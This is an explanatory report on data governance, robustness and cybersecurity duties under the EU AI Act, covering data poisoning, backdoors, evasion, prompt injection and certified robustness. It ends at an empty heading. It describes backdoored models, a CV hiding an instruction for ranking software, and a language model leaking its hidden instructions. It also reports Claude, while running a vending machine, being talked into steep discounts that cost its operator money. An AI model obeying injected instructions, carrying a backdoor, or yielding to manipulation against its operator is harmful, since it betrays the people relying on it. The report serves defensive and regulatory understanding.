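# Data governance and security requirements for robust AI systems under regulation

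## How data shape an AI system and why regulators care about robustness

Data governance is the set of decisions, roles and records by which an organisation controls how people choose, collect, label, check, store and change an AI system's data. Robustness is the system's ability to keep performing when its data are faulty, conditions change or someone tries to manipulate it. Lawmakers now require both by law. The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 requires makers of "high-risk" systems to govern the data (Article 10) and to make the systems accurate, robust and secure (Article 15). High-risk systems include those that score credit, sift job applicants or work inside medical devices.

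Data governance and security belong together because a machine-learning system is shaped by its data. Programmers write the rules for ordinary software, whereas developers of a machine-learning system gather examples, and a training algorithm adjusts the numbers inside a model, called parameters, until the model's outputs fit those examples. Flaws in the examples can therefore become flaws in the system, and a person who can change the examples can change the system without touching its code.

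Engineers use "robustness" to mean resistance to both accidents and attacks. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) explains that in the AI Act the term covers only unintended causes of failure, while deliberate ones fall under "cybersecurity". The wider meaning suits any discussion that does not depend on the Act's wording.

### Data from collection to live use

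An AI system might read chest X-rays and flag those that may show pneumonia. The quality of its data is how well they fit that purpose, which depends on whether they are relevant, representative, correct and complete. An archive with hardly any images of children is of poor quality for a children's ward, even if the images are sharp. Provenance is the record of where data or a model came from and what anyone has done to them since. For a batch of X-rays, it might include the hospital, the scanner and the contractor who cropped the images. Such records exist only if somebody has to keep them, and assigning that duty is part of data governance. For example, a hospital might require a named person to approve and log every new batch.

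The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021), the study behind the proposal for the AI Act, gives the example of a medical imaging device whose training data are skewed towards one segment of the population, so it may misdiagnose patients outside that segment. An attacker can deliberately cause a similar defect through data poisoning, which means inserting or altering some of the data from which a system learns. For instance, a spammer who gets doctored messages into a spam filter's training data can teach it to let spam through. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea et al., 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), traces the first cases to 2006, against software that generated signatures of computer worms, and to 2008, against spam filters. Developers who scrape their data from the web or take them from open datasets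 are especially exposed to poisoning.

People then label the examples, here as pneumonia or no pneumonia. Labellers get tired, misread their instructions or disagree about borderline cases, and the model learns their mistakes. An attacker who controls the labels can also swap them. Checking the labels is only a partial defence, because Vassilev and colleagues also describe "clean-label" poisoning, in which the attacker does not control the labels and manipulates only the samples.

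During training, an algorithm learns whatever pattern reduces its error, which may not be the pattern a doctor would use. If most of the pneumonia X-rays came from one hospital that stamps its name on the film, the model may learn to detect pneumonia from the stamp rather than the lungs. Attackers can also interfere with training by tampering with the data or the source code, including the random number generator or an open-source library. In federated learning, several participants train one model by sending updates to a central server, and any of them can send malicious updates.

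Developers hold some data back. On validation data they compare versions of the model, and on test data, which the model has not met, they estimate how well the chosen version will do. The estimate flatters the system if images of the same patient sit in both the training and the test set, or if all the images come from the same few hospitals and share the same gaps. A backdoor gets past testing by another route. It is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is in the input, as when an X-ray model reports healthy lungs whenever a small mark sits in one corner of the picture. Unless the testers happen to include the mark, the score can look like that of a clean model. (Programmers also use "backdoor" for a hidden way past a system's security, and the European Commission used it so in 2021.)

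Many organisations fine-tune a pre-trained model, which means training it further on a smaller set of their own data. Fine-tuning on a narrow set can degrade abilities the model already had. A potentially worse problem is model poisoning, which is tampering with a pre-trained model or component that others build on. For example, a hospital might download a free image model in which someone has planted a backdoor, and carefully selecting its own X-rays for fine-tuning may do nothing to remove it. Vassilev and colleagues use the term more broadly for any attack in which the adversary controls the model's parameters, which includes malicious updates in federated learning.

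Generative systems such as chatbots often also draw on documents they look up while running. They add passages from these documents to the model's input, a method known as retrieval-augmented generation. An outdated medical guideline in the document store leads to outdated advice, and an attacker who plants a false guideline there poisons the system's data even though the model is not retrained. Attackers can also place instructions in the model's input, or in documents it reads, to divert it from its intended use, which is known as prompt injection. For example, a job applicant might hide an instruction in a CV for the recruiter's software to rank the applicant first.

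Live input comes last and brings distribution shift, a difference between the data a system learned from and the data it meets in use. Nolte and colleagues mention a hospital's upgrade to a new X-ray machine, which can change how the images look even though the patients are the same. A system can also cause the shift itself. For example, film recommendations change what viewers like, and the viewers' new choices influence later recommendations.

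Attackers also manipulate live input. An adversarial example is an input altered to make a trained model err, and using one is called evasion. A common example is placing stickers on a stop sign so that a self-driving car reads it as a speed sign. In a confidentiality attack, the attacker tries to extract secret information about a system's training data or design. An outsider who queries a model many times may work out whether a particular patient's record was in the training set. If a system keeps learning after release, live input becomes training data, so poisoning remains possible for as long as the system runs.

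### Sorting attacks by goal, access and knowledge

A list of tricks is of little use to someone who has to write a rule or design a test. Vassilev and colleagues therefore classify attacks by the type of system, the stage of its life, and the attacker's goal, access and knowledge. Their goals follow the usual divisions of computer security. An attack on availability keeps other users from timely and reliable service. An attack on integrity makes the system produce the outputs the attacker wants, and an attack on privacy brings out restricted information. For predictive systems, those that classify or estimate rather than generate text or images, the main entries are these:

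| Attack | Attacker's goal | Access the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Availability or integrity | Part of the training data |
| Backdoor poisoning | Integrity | Part of the training data and the input in use, or the source code |
| Model poisoning | Availability or integrity | The model's parameters |
| Evasion | Integrity | The input in use, or the ability to send queries |
| Energy-latency attack (inputs that slow the system or drive up its power use) | Availability | The ability to send queries |
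| Inference about training data, or copying of the model | Privacy | The ability to send queries |

The access column matters for data governance because good records and tight control over who may add data hinder an attacker who needs the training set. These measures do little against evasion, which requires access only to a finished system's input, so a provider with perfectly kept datasets could still sell a product that a few stickers can defeat.

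Attacks on generative systems are harder to classify by the attacker's goal, because one technique can serve several goals. Vassilev and colleagues list prompt injection under all four goals in their scheme, which are to compromise availability, integrity or privacy, or to misuse the model by getting around the limits its developer has placed on it.

Finally, attacks differ in how much the attacker knows about the system. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything, including the training data and architecture. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing and uses the same interface as any customer. Gray-box attacks fall in between; for example, the attacker might know the architecture but not the parameters. White-box assumptions are very strong, and researchers use them to test a system against the worst possible opponent. Black-box attacks are more practical. A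 claim that a system withstood an attack therefore means little unless the tester states what the attacker knew.

The NIST document is voluntary guidance. It does not cover ordinary hacking of the computers that run a model, or failures without an adversary, such as those caused by the unrepresentative archive and the new X-ray machine, which can harm the same patients.

### Why compliance depends on robustness

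An inspector who checks an AI system before it goes on sale learns how it behaves on the data used in that check, but most other duties rest on the assumption that it will keep behaving that way. Article 15, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires the instructions for use to state the system's accuracy and requires performance to stay consistent throughout the lifecycle. A hospital that relies on the stated figure and then buys a new scanner no longer knows whether the figure holds. Similarly, a discrimination test that finds equal error rates for men and women does not guarantee equal rates in a population the test set did not contain, and an attacker who selectively poisons the data can create a gap where there was none.

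Human oversight also suffers, because a doctor who supervises the system can correct only the mistakes they recognize. Nolte and colleagues point out that adversarial changes are often difficult or even impossible for a human overseer to detect.

The European Commission observed in 2021 that conformity assessment, the check a product must pass before it reaches the market, was designed mainly for products that are "stable" after deployment, whereas some AI systems change considerably. A substantial modification normally requires a new assessment, but the law did not make clear what counts as one when a system keeps learning. Freezing the model does not remove the difficulty, because scanners, patients and methods of attack still change, and nothing prompts a new assessment if nobody has modified the product.

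Buyers cannot easily find such defects themselves. A hospital can try a product for a month and judge whether it is quick and convenient, but it cannot tell which patients are missing from the training data or whether the model contains a backdoor that has not yet been triggered. The European Commission wrote that even the most advanced experts have limited ability to monitor "black box" systems. It considered a voluntary label, which would inform buyers and move some demand towards labelled products, but it was unsure how large this effect would be, and therefore how much incentive suppliers would have to apply.

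An obvious objection to regulation is that firms already want their products to work, because customers desert those that fail. The European Commission accepted much of this argument and based its cost estimates on it. It estimated that the duties on data, documentation and information for users would cost at most €10,780 per system, for a system that costs €170,000 to develop. It listed robustness and accuracy separately, at €10,733, reasoning that only firms below standard business practice would have to spend the money. A firm that had done nothing before would therefore pay about twice the €10,780. All these figures come from a model of working hours and wage rates, not from observations of what firms spend.

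The Commission answered this objection in an annex to the assessment, quoted by Nolte and colleagues, where it wanted the requirements in law "so that substandard operators need to improve their procedures". The strength of this reply depends on how many such operators there are. A better argument, which the reply does not use, is that the person harmed by a failure is often not the customer who bought the system. If a lender's model wrongly rejects one group of applicants, the lender may lose very little, while the applicants, who did not choose the software, lose a loan.

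The concession is also limited to robustness and accuracy. It does not mention attacks, and the cost tables have no separate line for cybersecurity. Firms have an interest in making products that work under their customers' everyday conditions, but less interest in protecting against a rare attack that mostly harms third parties. Existing law did not make up for this weaker incentive. According to the European Commission, EU safety legislation in 2021 set no specific safety or performance requirements for AI systems, and cybersecurity certification was voluntary.

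### What a regulator can ask to see

To require robustness, a law must require some evidence of it. The most demanding kind is mathematical proof, such as a guarantee that no manipulation up to a stated size can change a prediction. Such a proof cannot show that a real attacker will stay within that limit. Proofs are also scarce. Widely used machine-learning algorithms have no security proofs of the kind modern cryptography often relies on, and Vassilev and colleagues write that developers adopt most defences because they appear to work in practice.

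The common substitute is testing, in which testers run the system on difficult data or attack it and count the failures. These tests do not show how the system would handle a method of attack that nobody has devised yet. In an audit, someone other than the developer examines the datasets, the paperwork or the system in operation. The auditor depends on what the firm recorded and agreed to hand over, and cannot confirm that nobody altered the data before the records began.

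Once a system is in use, its operator can log inputs, outputs and errors. The log can reveal a decline in performance that no earlier check could have caught, but only if someone later learns the right answers. A lender, for example, never finds out whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. Incident reports describe actual failures, with real victims and often a known cause. They can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because nobody can count unnoticed attacks or the systems with the same weakness that no one has yet tried to exploit.

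## What the EU AI Act requires of data, robustness and security

The AI Act mostly describes what a high-risk system has to achieve and leaves the technical detail to standards. Nearly all its duties fall on the provider, which is the organisation that develops a system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. The deployer, which uses the system professionally, has fewer duties. For the chest X-ray system, a software company is the provider and the hospital is the deployer.

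Articles 10 and 15 do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

### Article 10 and the quality of data

Article 10 covers the training, validation and test data of any high-risk system that contains a trained model. If a high-risk system uses only human-written rules, the article applies only to its test data.

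The second paragraph requires data governance practices suited to the system's purpose. These must cover the design choices, how the provider collected, labelled and cleaned the data, where the data came from, what the provider assumes they measure, and whether it has enough suitable data. For personal data, the provider must also know why they were originally collected. The X-ray company would have to know which hospitals supplied its images and state its assumptions, for example that a radiologist's written report is a reliable sign of pneumonia.

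The provider must then examine the data for biases that are likely to endanger health or safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and take steps to detect, prevent and mitigate them. It must also identify gaps in the data that prevent compliance and work out how to close them. Article 10 prescribes no test for bias and sets no threshold for unacceptable bias. Its list of practices also does not mention tampering. Recording where data came from helps trace a poisoned batch, but the duty to guard against poisoning is in Article 15.

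Article 10(3) requires datasets to be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, "to the best extent possible", complete and free of errors. The 2021 proposal set the same requirements without these qualifiers. Taken literally, it would have ruled out nearly every large dataset, because people make mistakes when they label data. The adopted wording is workable, but it shifts attention from the data to the provider's effort. An inspector who finds that 3% of the X-ray labels are wrong must also find out what further checking was possible before deciding whether the company broke the law. Article 10 does not specify whether "possible" takes account of cost.

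The data must also have suitable statistical properties, including for the groups of people on whom the system will be used. A combination of datasets may meet these criteria, so the company could supplement an archive that has few children with one from a children's hospital. The fourth paragraph requires the data to reflect the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting of use, as far as the system's purpose demands. This helps prevent distribution shift, but it covers only the setting the provider had in mind and does not help when a hospital later replaces its scanner.

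### Sensitive data for correcting bias

The company cannot check whether its system misses pneumonia more often in one ethnic group unless it knows which patients belong to that group. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, generally forbids organisations from processing such sensitive data. Article 10(5) of the original AI Act made an exception for providers of high-risk systems, allowing them to use this data to find and correct bias. The EU's Omnibus puts the exception in a new Article 4a and extends it to deployers of high-risk systems, and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. Article 4a does not require the newly covered providers and deployers to look for bias.

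An organisation may use sensitive data to correct bias only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, cannot serve that purpose. It must pseudonymise the sensitive data, restrict and document access, and record why it needed them. It may not pass them to other parties, and it must delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. In January 2026, according to the National Law Review, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor recommended limiting such processing to what is strictly necessary, a limit the adopted text contains.

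Two of these conditions fit badly with other parts of the Act. Article 15 requires a system to perform consistently throughout its life. Bias can return when the patients change, but by then the provider must have deleted the data it would need to repeat the test, and would have to collect them again. Read literally, the ban on access by other parties would also prevent an independent auditor from using the data to check the provider's result.

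### Article 15 and the three kinds of performance

Article 15 begins by requiring high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It sets no figures, but the Commission must encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, according to the text on the European Commission's website.

The rule on robustness requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings, especially those from contact with people or other systems. Providers must take technical and organisational measures, which may include redundancy such as a backup or a fail-safe plan. If a file is damaged, for instance, the X-ray system might pass the image to a radiologist without giving a result.

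Providers of systems that keep learning after release must also eliminate or reduce the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. A lender whose model wrongly rejects one group, for example, never collects the repayment data that would correct the mistake. Nolte and colleagues point out that systems that do not keep learning can also have feedback loops. The rule does not cover these systems, although the general duty of accuracy may still apply to them.

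Article 15's cybersecurity provisions require resilience against attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter a system's use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, the provider's technical solutions must include measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples, confidentiality attacks and "model flaws". Trying to keep attackers out is therefore not enough. To deal with a poisoned training set, a provider would also need a way to notice the poisoning, withdraw the model, remove the bad data and limit the harm in the meantime.

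The Act describes data poisoning only in terms of training data, so the description does not cover a false guideline planted in a chatbot's document store. Its list of attacks does not name prompt injection either. However, the list is not exhaustive, so the Act's general duty of resilience can still cover both.

### The articles that support both

A provider has to read Article 15 together with Article 9 to work out what "appropriate" means. Article 9 requires the provider to run a risk-management process throughout the system's life, in which it identifies foreseeable risks, chooses measures against them and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The provider must also test the system against metrics and thresholds it set beforehand.

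Article 11 requires technical documentation covering the origin of the datasets, the labelling and cleaning methods, the test reports and the security measures. Article 12 requires the system to record events automatically, so that people can identify risky situations later. Article 13 requires instructions that tell the organisation using the system, such as a hospital, how accurate, robust and secure it proved in testing, and which circumstances could change that. Article 14 requires a design that lets people understand, override and stop the system. Article 17 requires the provider to have a quality management system that includes procedures for handling data.

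After the sale, the provider must collect and analyse information on the system's performance (Article 72) and report serious incidents. The European Union's Omnibus dropped the planned compulsory template for this monitoring, and the Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. The hospital must monitor the system, keep its logs and, where it controls the input data, make sure they are relevant and sufficiently representative. This last duty matters for the new scanner because the provider may not know the hospital has bought it.

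Bueno Momcilovic, Buesser and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Assuring EU AI Act Compliance and Adversarial Robustness of LLMs*, counted 23 duties across the Act that concern safety, cybersecurity, robustness or related matters. More than half fall on providers of high-risk systems. Many of the duties depend on words such as "suitable" or "reasonably foreseeable", so the provider has to argue that its measures are enough. The paper gives the example of a language model that leaks its hidden instructions when a prompt contains certain characters. The provider could filter out those characters, refine the filter through testing or, at greater cost, retrain the model. Article 15 does not specify which of these steps is enough.

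In *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources*, Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues (2026) examined how much of this framework concerns problems specific to AI. They divided Articles 9 to 15 into 87 requirements. Four raters then separated those that address an AI-specific risk, such as biased data, from those that prescribe a process or a document. Only 27 of the 87, or 31%, addressed an AI-specific risk.

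| Article | Subject | Requirements | Those addressing AI-specific risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Risk management | 18 | 0 |
| 10 | Data and data governance | 19 | 11 |
| 11 | Technical documentation | 6 | 0 |
| 12 | Automatic records | 8 | 0 |
| 13 | Information for deployers | 16 | 2 |
| 14 | Human oversight | 12 | 8 |
| 15 | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | 8 | 6 |

The share is a poor measure of how demanding the Act is, because the method gives every requirement the same weight. The sentence listing the attacks in Article 15 counts as much as the duty to print the provider's contact details. The four raters, all from the same institution, also agreed least on which requirements address AI-specific risks.

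The exercise also produced a more useful list of 40 sources of risk, from wrong labels to people's tendency to trust a machine too much. Schnitzer and colleagues found no explicit mention of distribution shift in the Act, which is surprising because the law requires consistent performance. A provider still has to deal with it, since Article 9 covers all foreseeable risks and Article 15 mentions faults in the system's environment. But a firm that used the articles as a checklist could miss it.

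### Unclear and undefined terms

Nolte and colleagues wrote the most detailed legal analysis of Article 15 among the works discussed here. They relied on the article's wording, its drafting history and the technical literature, because nobody has had to comply with the article yet.

They start from the Act's split between unintended failures (robustness) and deliberate ones (cybersecurity). The history supports this reading. The EU's 2019 ethics guidelines counted resistance to attack as part of technical robustness, and the 2021 proposal was the first official document to move it to cybersecurity. But the Act does not keep to the split consistently. Recital 27 still mentions attempts to alter a system under "technical robustness", and recital 115 lists the accidental leak of a general-purpose model among the threats to cybersecurity. (Recitals are the explanatory paragraphs before the articles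 and are not strictly binding.) The split is also hard to apply when the cause of a failure is unknown. For example, if a thousand X-rays are mislabelled, the company may be unable to tell whether a contractor was careless or took a bribe.

The cause of a failure matters because the required level of resilience seems to differ. Systems must be "as resilient as possible" to faults but only "resilient" to attacks. Nolte and colleagues conclude that the duty of robustness is slightly stricter, perhaps because a provider has more control over faults than over attackers. The Act's wording supports their conclusion, but the explanation is weaker, since a provider can't control which scanner a hospital chooses but can decide who may add images to its training set.

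The difference may also be small, because for both duties the provider must consider the system's purpose and the state of the art, and may leave an acceptable residual risk. Providers cannot take "as resilient as possible" literally if greater robustness reduces accuracy, which Article 15 also requires. Researchers disagree about whether this trade-off is unavoidable.

The Act regulates whole systems, while researchers mostly study models. A system also includes sensors, databases, a user interface and software that prepares the input. Nolte and colleagues argue that providers must assess each component separately and then combine the results. That is a sensible minimum, but components that pass separately can still fail together. For example, software that correctly removes noise from an image might also erase the faint shadows the model relies on. Unlike that component-by-component approach,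 the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 treat linked AI systems as one when deciding whether the combination is high-risk, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*. A provider would do well to test the components and then the whole system.

Accuracy raises a similar difficulty, because the Act lets the provider choose the metric. Testers usually measure robustness by comparing a model's accuracy on ordinary data with its accuracy on altered data. Suppose 50 of 1,000 X-rays show pneumonia. A model finds 40 of them, but only 10 after the hospital changes its scanner, and it never mistakes healthy lungs for pneumonia. Its overall accuracy falls only from 99% to 96%, which looks robust, but the share of pneumonia cases it finds falls from 80% to 20%. Article 9 prevents a provider from choosing overall accuracy after seeing the results, but not from choosing it in advance.

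"Consistent" has no definition either. Nolte and colleagues suggest it means low variance, with performance staying close to its average over time. Variance alone would be a poor test, because a system that is right 70% of the time every month would count as more consistent than one that improves from 85% to 95%. A regulator would also need a minimum level of accuracy, which could be the level the provider declares in the instructions.

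"Model flaws" is the most obscure term in Article 15, because it appears in a list of attacks but is not one. It could mean ordinary programming errors. Nolte and colleagues prefer to read it as flaws that allow someone to exploit an AI-specific vulnerability. This reading fits the context but adds little, since a vulnerability is already a weakness that someone can exploit.

They also propose a test that counts a vulnerability as AI-specific if it would disappear when a program with hand-written rules replaced the model. The test works for data poisoning, because such a program has no training data. It works less well for evasion, which Article 15 lists as AI-specific but which would survive the replacement. Spammers, for example, can get past a hand-written list of forbidden words by misspelling them.

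A final gap concerns organisational measures, such as staff training and rules about who may approve new data. Article 15 requires them for robustness but mentions only technical solutions for cybersecurity. The GDPR and the EU's NIS 2 Directive on network security require both kinds of measure. Nolte and colleagues argue that the deployer's duty to take organisational measures when using the system partly fills this gap. However, that duty does not address poisoning that happens before the deployer receives the product. The provider's duties under Articles 10 and 17 fill more of the gap, because they require procedures for collecting, labelling and storing data. The requirement to "respond to" attacks also seems to imply that the provider must assign someone to do so.

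### Why Article 15 fits AI agents badly

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal through a series of actions, often using other software, with little human supervision. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue that the Act's performance measures suit systems with a fixed task and a known right answer. An agent that allocates scarce housing assistance has to weigh efficiency, fairness and local priorities, so there may be no single correct decision to measure its accuracy against. If accuracy has no clear meaning, neither does consistency, because testers usually measure it as variation in accuracy or robustness.

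Their main example is an experiment in which the AI company Anthropic let its model Claude run an office vending machine. Claude found suppliers and adjusted its stock, but it also sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked for them. A later version did much better in Anthropic's offices, then lost more than $1,000 at the *Wall Street Journal*. A vending machine is not a high-risk system, but a recruitment agent could also do well on some tasks or in some settings and fail in others.

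The example only weakly supports the point about accuracy, because profit is a clear measure and Claude failed by it. Article 15 also lets providers choose other metrics, such as the share of tasks completed. The example is better evidence that a single average does not show where an agent fails, and that success in one office does not guarantee success in another.

Gardhouse and colleagues consider robustness the most suitable of the three measures because it concerns stable behaviour under changing conditions. But they object that Article 15 points mainly to backups and fail-safe plans, which help when a component breaks down but do little when every component works and the agent pursues its goal in a way nobody intended. The duty to be "as resilient as possible" is wider than these examples, so a regulator could interpret it to cover such behaviour. However, it is doubtful that an agent's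 pursuit of a badly chosen goal counts as an "error, fault or inconsistency".

The rule on cybersecurity has a similar gap. It is unclear whether the employees who talked Claude into discounts were "unauthorised third parties" who exploited a vulnerability, because they were its customers and were allowed to talk to it. Nolte and colleagues would probably say they were, since they treat jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety limits) as a cybersecurity issue.

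Article 9 helps only in part, because it is limited to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. Gardhouse and colleagues therefore worry that deployers, who decide which tools and permissions an agent receives, have such light duties.

### General-purpose models with systemic risk

Different rules apply to general-purpose AI models, such as the language models behind chatbots. The strictest are for models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Article 55 requires providers of these models to evaluate them, including through adversarial testing, in which testers attack a model to find weaknesses. Providers must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. These duties have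 applied since August 2025.

Article 15 requires a high-risk system to keep working properly when someone attacks it. The security duty in Article 55 has the further purpose of protecting general-purpose models from theft, because a thief who copies a model's parameters can remove its safeguards and use it freely. Article 55 requires an "adequate" level of security and Article 15 an "appropriate" one, but the French, German, Spanish and Italian versions each use one word for both. Nolte and colleagues point this out when discussing whether the English wording sets a lower standard for general-purpose models.

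Article 55 contains no duty of robustness against unintended causes and no data standard like Article 10's. Providers of general-purpose models must document how they looked for unsuitable sources and biases, but their data need not be representative. This creates a problem for firms that use a general-purpose tool for a high-risk purpose, such as sifting CVs. Such a firm can itself become the provider of a high-risk system, as Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) explains. On a strict reading, it would then be responsible for training data it has never seen.

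The Omnibus requires the original provider of the tool to help by supplying documentation, information about known limitations and access for testing. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, that duty does not apply if the original provider clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one.

The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets out in detail how providers can meet their duties. Gardhouse and colleagues write that following it brings a presumption of conformity, the legal assumption that a provider meets the requirements. But according to the recitals of the European Union's Omnibus, the codes grant no such presumption, although providers may rely on a code that has passed an official assessment.

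Under the Code's chapter on safety and security, every provider of such a model must assess four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The chapter suits agents better than Article 15 does because it requires tests of what a model can do when it has tools and acts over many steps. But Gardhouse and colleagues note that outside evaluators examine a model only at intervals and may miss misuse that builds up slowly.

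Under the Code, providers should state which attackers their security protections are meant to withstand, and these must include insiders. Article 15 does not clearly cover an employee who has permission to handle the training data. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), the Code also requires providers to assign four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. Providers must give the people in these roles enough money, staff, information and computing power.

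### Overlap with other EU law

The Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for hardware and software sold in the EU. A high-risk AI system that meets them counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15, as far as the manufacturer's EU declaration of conformity covers the same points. The EU's Omnibus repeats this rule in the AI Act to make it more visible. If the declaration covers passwords and software updates but not data poisoning, the provider must still prove that the system meets the rest of Article 15. The declaration never replaces the duties on accuracy and robustness. The Cyber Resilience Act excludes medical devices, so the X-ray company cannot use this rule.

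A certificate under the EU's Cybersecurity Act, which set up a voluntary certification scheme, has a similar effect. Nolte and colleagues see a conflict because the Cybersecurity Act's definition of a cyber threat includes accidents, while Article 15 limits cybersecurity to deliberate acts. The conflict probably matters little in practice, because a certificate counts only for the parts of Article 15 that it covers, and a provider is no worse off if the certificate also covers accidents.

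The GDPR also applies whenever the data concern identifiable people. It requires personal data to be accurate, meaning correct and, where necessary, up to date. In Article 15 of the AI Act, "accuracy" refers instead to the correctness of the system's outputs. An archive in which every patient's record is correct meets the GDPR's accuracy requirement, but it may still contain too few children to satisfy Article 10 of the AI Act. Article 32 of the GDPR requires technical and organisational measures that protect personal data and suit the risk. Measures such as access control can serve both laws because they protect patients' records from theft and poisoning.

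### Dates, guidelines and fines

Under the original Act, the high-risk duties would have applied from 2 August 2026 to the listed uses, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in regulated products. The European Union delayed these dates by 16 and 12 months respectively, citing the late arrival of standards and national authorities.

Systems on the market before these dates are largely exempt until their design changes significantly. A system counts as on the market once the provider has lawfully sold one unit of the same type and model. A recruitment tool that first goes on sale in November 2027 can therefore stay on sale without meeting Articles 10 or 15. This gives providers a reason to leave old systems unchanged, even when a redesign would make them more secure.

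Under the Omnibus, Articles 10 and 15 also no longer apply directly to most machinery. The Commission must add corresponding requirements to the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028. For other regulated products, it must specify by 2 August 2027 where existing product law gives equal protection and can replace parts of Articles 9 to 15.

Article 96 obliges the Commission to write guidelines on applying Articles 8 to 15. The drafts it published on 19 May 2026 address the preliminary question of which systems are high-risk, according to Data Protection Report. No guidelines on Articles 10 or 15 were known by December 2026. Guidelines for AI in regulated products are due by 1 August 2027.

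Providers that breach Article 10 or 15 risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms, the limit is the lower of the two. The Commission can fine providers of general-purpose models up to €15 million or 3%. Giving authorities false or misleading information can lead to a fine of up to €7.5 million or 1%. The 2021 proposal set higher maximums of €30 million or 6% for a breach of Article 10, the same as for a prohibited use of AI, and €20 million or 4% for a breach of Article 15.

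## What can be proved mathematically about robustness

A provider facing these fines would like to show an inspector that nobody can manipulate its system. Testing cannot show this, because testers try only some of the possible manipulations. Suppose an attacker may make each pixel of a small grey X-ray, 224 pixels square, one brightness step lighter or darker, or leave it unchanged. The number of possible images has about 24,000 digits. Even if a tester tries a million of them and the diagnosis never changes, an attacker may still find one that changes it. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) point out in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that researchers later used stronger attacks to break many defences that had withstood the known ones.

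Certified robustness is a guarantee that no manipulation up to a stated size can change a prediction. It holds even against attacks that nobody has invented yet, provided they stay within that size. A certified prediction can still be wrong, so researchers report "certified accuracy", the share of test inputs that a system both classifies correctly and certifies.

Proving robustness by analysing the network itself is rarely practical. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) notes that calculating exactly how often a network withstands attack is NP-hard. This means no known method can do it quickly for every network. Randomised smoothing and partition voting avoid this difficulty by taking many votes and proving how many an attacker can change.

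### A certificate for altered inputs

In randomised smoothing, the system makes many copies of an X-ray, adds random noise to every pixel and has the model classify each copy. It returns the most frequent answer. The noise follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, and a larger standard deviation, σ, means stronger noise.

Suppose the model classifies 90% of the noisy copies of an X-ray as "pneumonia" and 10% as "healthy". An attacker who alters the X-ray shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies. If the shift is small, the new cloud mostly overlaps the old one, so only some of the classifications can change. To find the worst case, Cohen and colleagues consider every model that would give this 90% result and pick the one whose majority classification changes with the smallest shift. That model divides all possible images by a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's shift, with 90%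 of the original cloud on the pneumonia side. Because the noise is normally distributed, the boundary lies 1.28 standard deviations of the noise (1.28σ) from the original image. The attacker must move the image at least that far before half the cloud is on the healthy side and the majority changes.

The general formula for the safe distance, or radius, is

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Here pA is the probability of the most frequent answer and pB that of the runner-up. Φ⁻¹, the inverse normal function, converts a probability into a number of standard deviations from the mean. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.64. The theorem assumes nothing about the model, so it applies to networks of any design. Nobody can prove a larger radius from these probabilities alone.

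The radius measures distance as the square root of the summed squares of all pixel changes, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. Within a radius of 0.64, an attacker could change one pixel by 163 of the 255 brightness steps, or 1,000 pixels by about 5 steps each. A sticker that covers 2,500 pixels could change each of them by only about 3 steps, so the stickers on the stop sign are far outside the guarantee. If a new scanner makes every pixel of the small X-ray one step brighter, the image moves by 0.88, which is also outside the guarantee. The diagnosis may well stay the same, but the certificate no longer guarantees it. These certificates therefore help with faint, deliberate alterations but offer little assurance under distribution shift.

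Cohen and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories:

| Noise level σ | Accuracy on unaltered images | Radius | Certified accuracy at that radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 0.5 | 49% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 1.0 | 37% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 2.0 | 19% |
| 1.00 | 44% | 3.0 | 12% |

Stronger noise makes larger radii possible but hides details needed to classify the image. Each certificate required 100,000 noisy copies and took 110 seconds, while classifying an image without a certificate took 100 copies and 0.15 seconds. Because the method samples the noise, each certificate has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong.

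A certificate applies to a single image. In a conformity assessment, the provider could report how many of its test images have certificates, but a new patient's X-ray will have one only if the hospital runs the long calculation on it.

### A certificate for poisoned training data

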